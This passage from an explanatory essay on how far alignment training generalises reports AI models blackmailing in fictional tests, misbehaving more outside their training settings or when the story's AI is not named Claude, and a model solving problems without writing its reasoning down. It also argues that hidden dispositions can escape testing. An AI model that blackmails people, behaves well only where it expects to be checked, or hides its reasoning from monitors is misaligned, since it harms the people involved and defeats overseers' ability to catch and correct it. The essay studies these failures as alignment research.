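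Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the blackmail tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. But when audited in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. No one could have predicted this from the blackmail results alone.

A small change of setting could also expose a difference. In one of the fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude, so part of its good conduct apparently depended on the name. Kutasov and colleagues think that when the name was different, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave.

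Training on material even less like the tests also improved the results. Documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories did not target blackmail. The improvement lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less carry-over, in early negative results with documents about aligned or misaligned AIs. The misaligned documents made a model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference which kind of document the model was trained on. The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Still, it is unsafe to assume that training a model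 on documents about good AIs will make it good.

Anthropic's later *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is more cautious. It states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Together, the results suggest that carry-over is possible but that developers cannot yet rely on it.

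### Easy to keep, hard to identify

The same broad region supports two different conclusions. The hopeful one is that good behaviour is easy to keep. If most small changes to the weights leave a model honest, its developers don't have to get every weight right, and the comparison with a telephone number, which fails if one digit is wrong, does not apply. Refusal supports this conclusion, but only for random changes. The finding that a few million tokens of good advice can improve behaviour in situations the advice did not cover also supports it.

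On the worrying conclusion, good behaviour says little about the values that produce it. A larger set of settings that pass the tests has room for more dispositions that differ elsewhere. Suppose two models would act differently in one situation out of every 10,000. A test of 1,000 situations drawn at random has a chance of

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

of finding no difference between them. More tests would eventually separate these two. But if the models differ only when they act on their own, no number of ordinary conversations will do so. This is close to what happened with Claude 4. According to Kutasov and colleagues, its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, and the failures appeared when the model could use tools.

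How much the second conclusion matters depends on where people use the AI. Hidden differences may never show in familiar situations, as with Fodor's frog, but in unfamiliar ones safety depends on which of the possible dispositions training produced. Belrose and Pope's reply to the overfitting argument gives some reason for optimism, because training often produces solutions that generalise well, though emergent misalignment shows that a harmful disposition can generalise well too.

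Varied training removes some of the hidden differences. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, simulated the evolution of logic circuits and RNA structures under goals that kept changing but were always combinations of the same subgoals. The organisms that evolved this way adapted quickly to new combinations. Kutasov and colleagues saw something similar in safety training. When they varied the instructions and added descriptions of tools that the model never needed, its behaviour in the fictional dilemmas improved faster, even though the users' requests stayed the same.

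Developers can also look for differences that behaviour does not reveal. One way is to read a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore works on methods that inspect a model's internal signals directly. Similarly, a biologist can sequence two ribozymes that work equally well and see that they differ, but needs an experiment or a good theory of how the molecule works to know which will work better in a new chemical solution.
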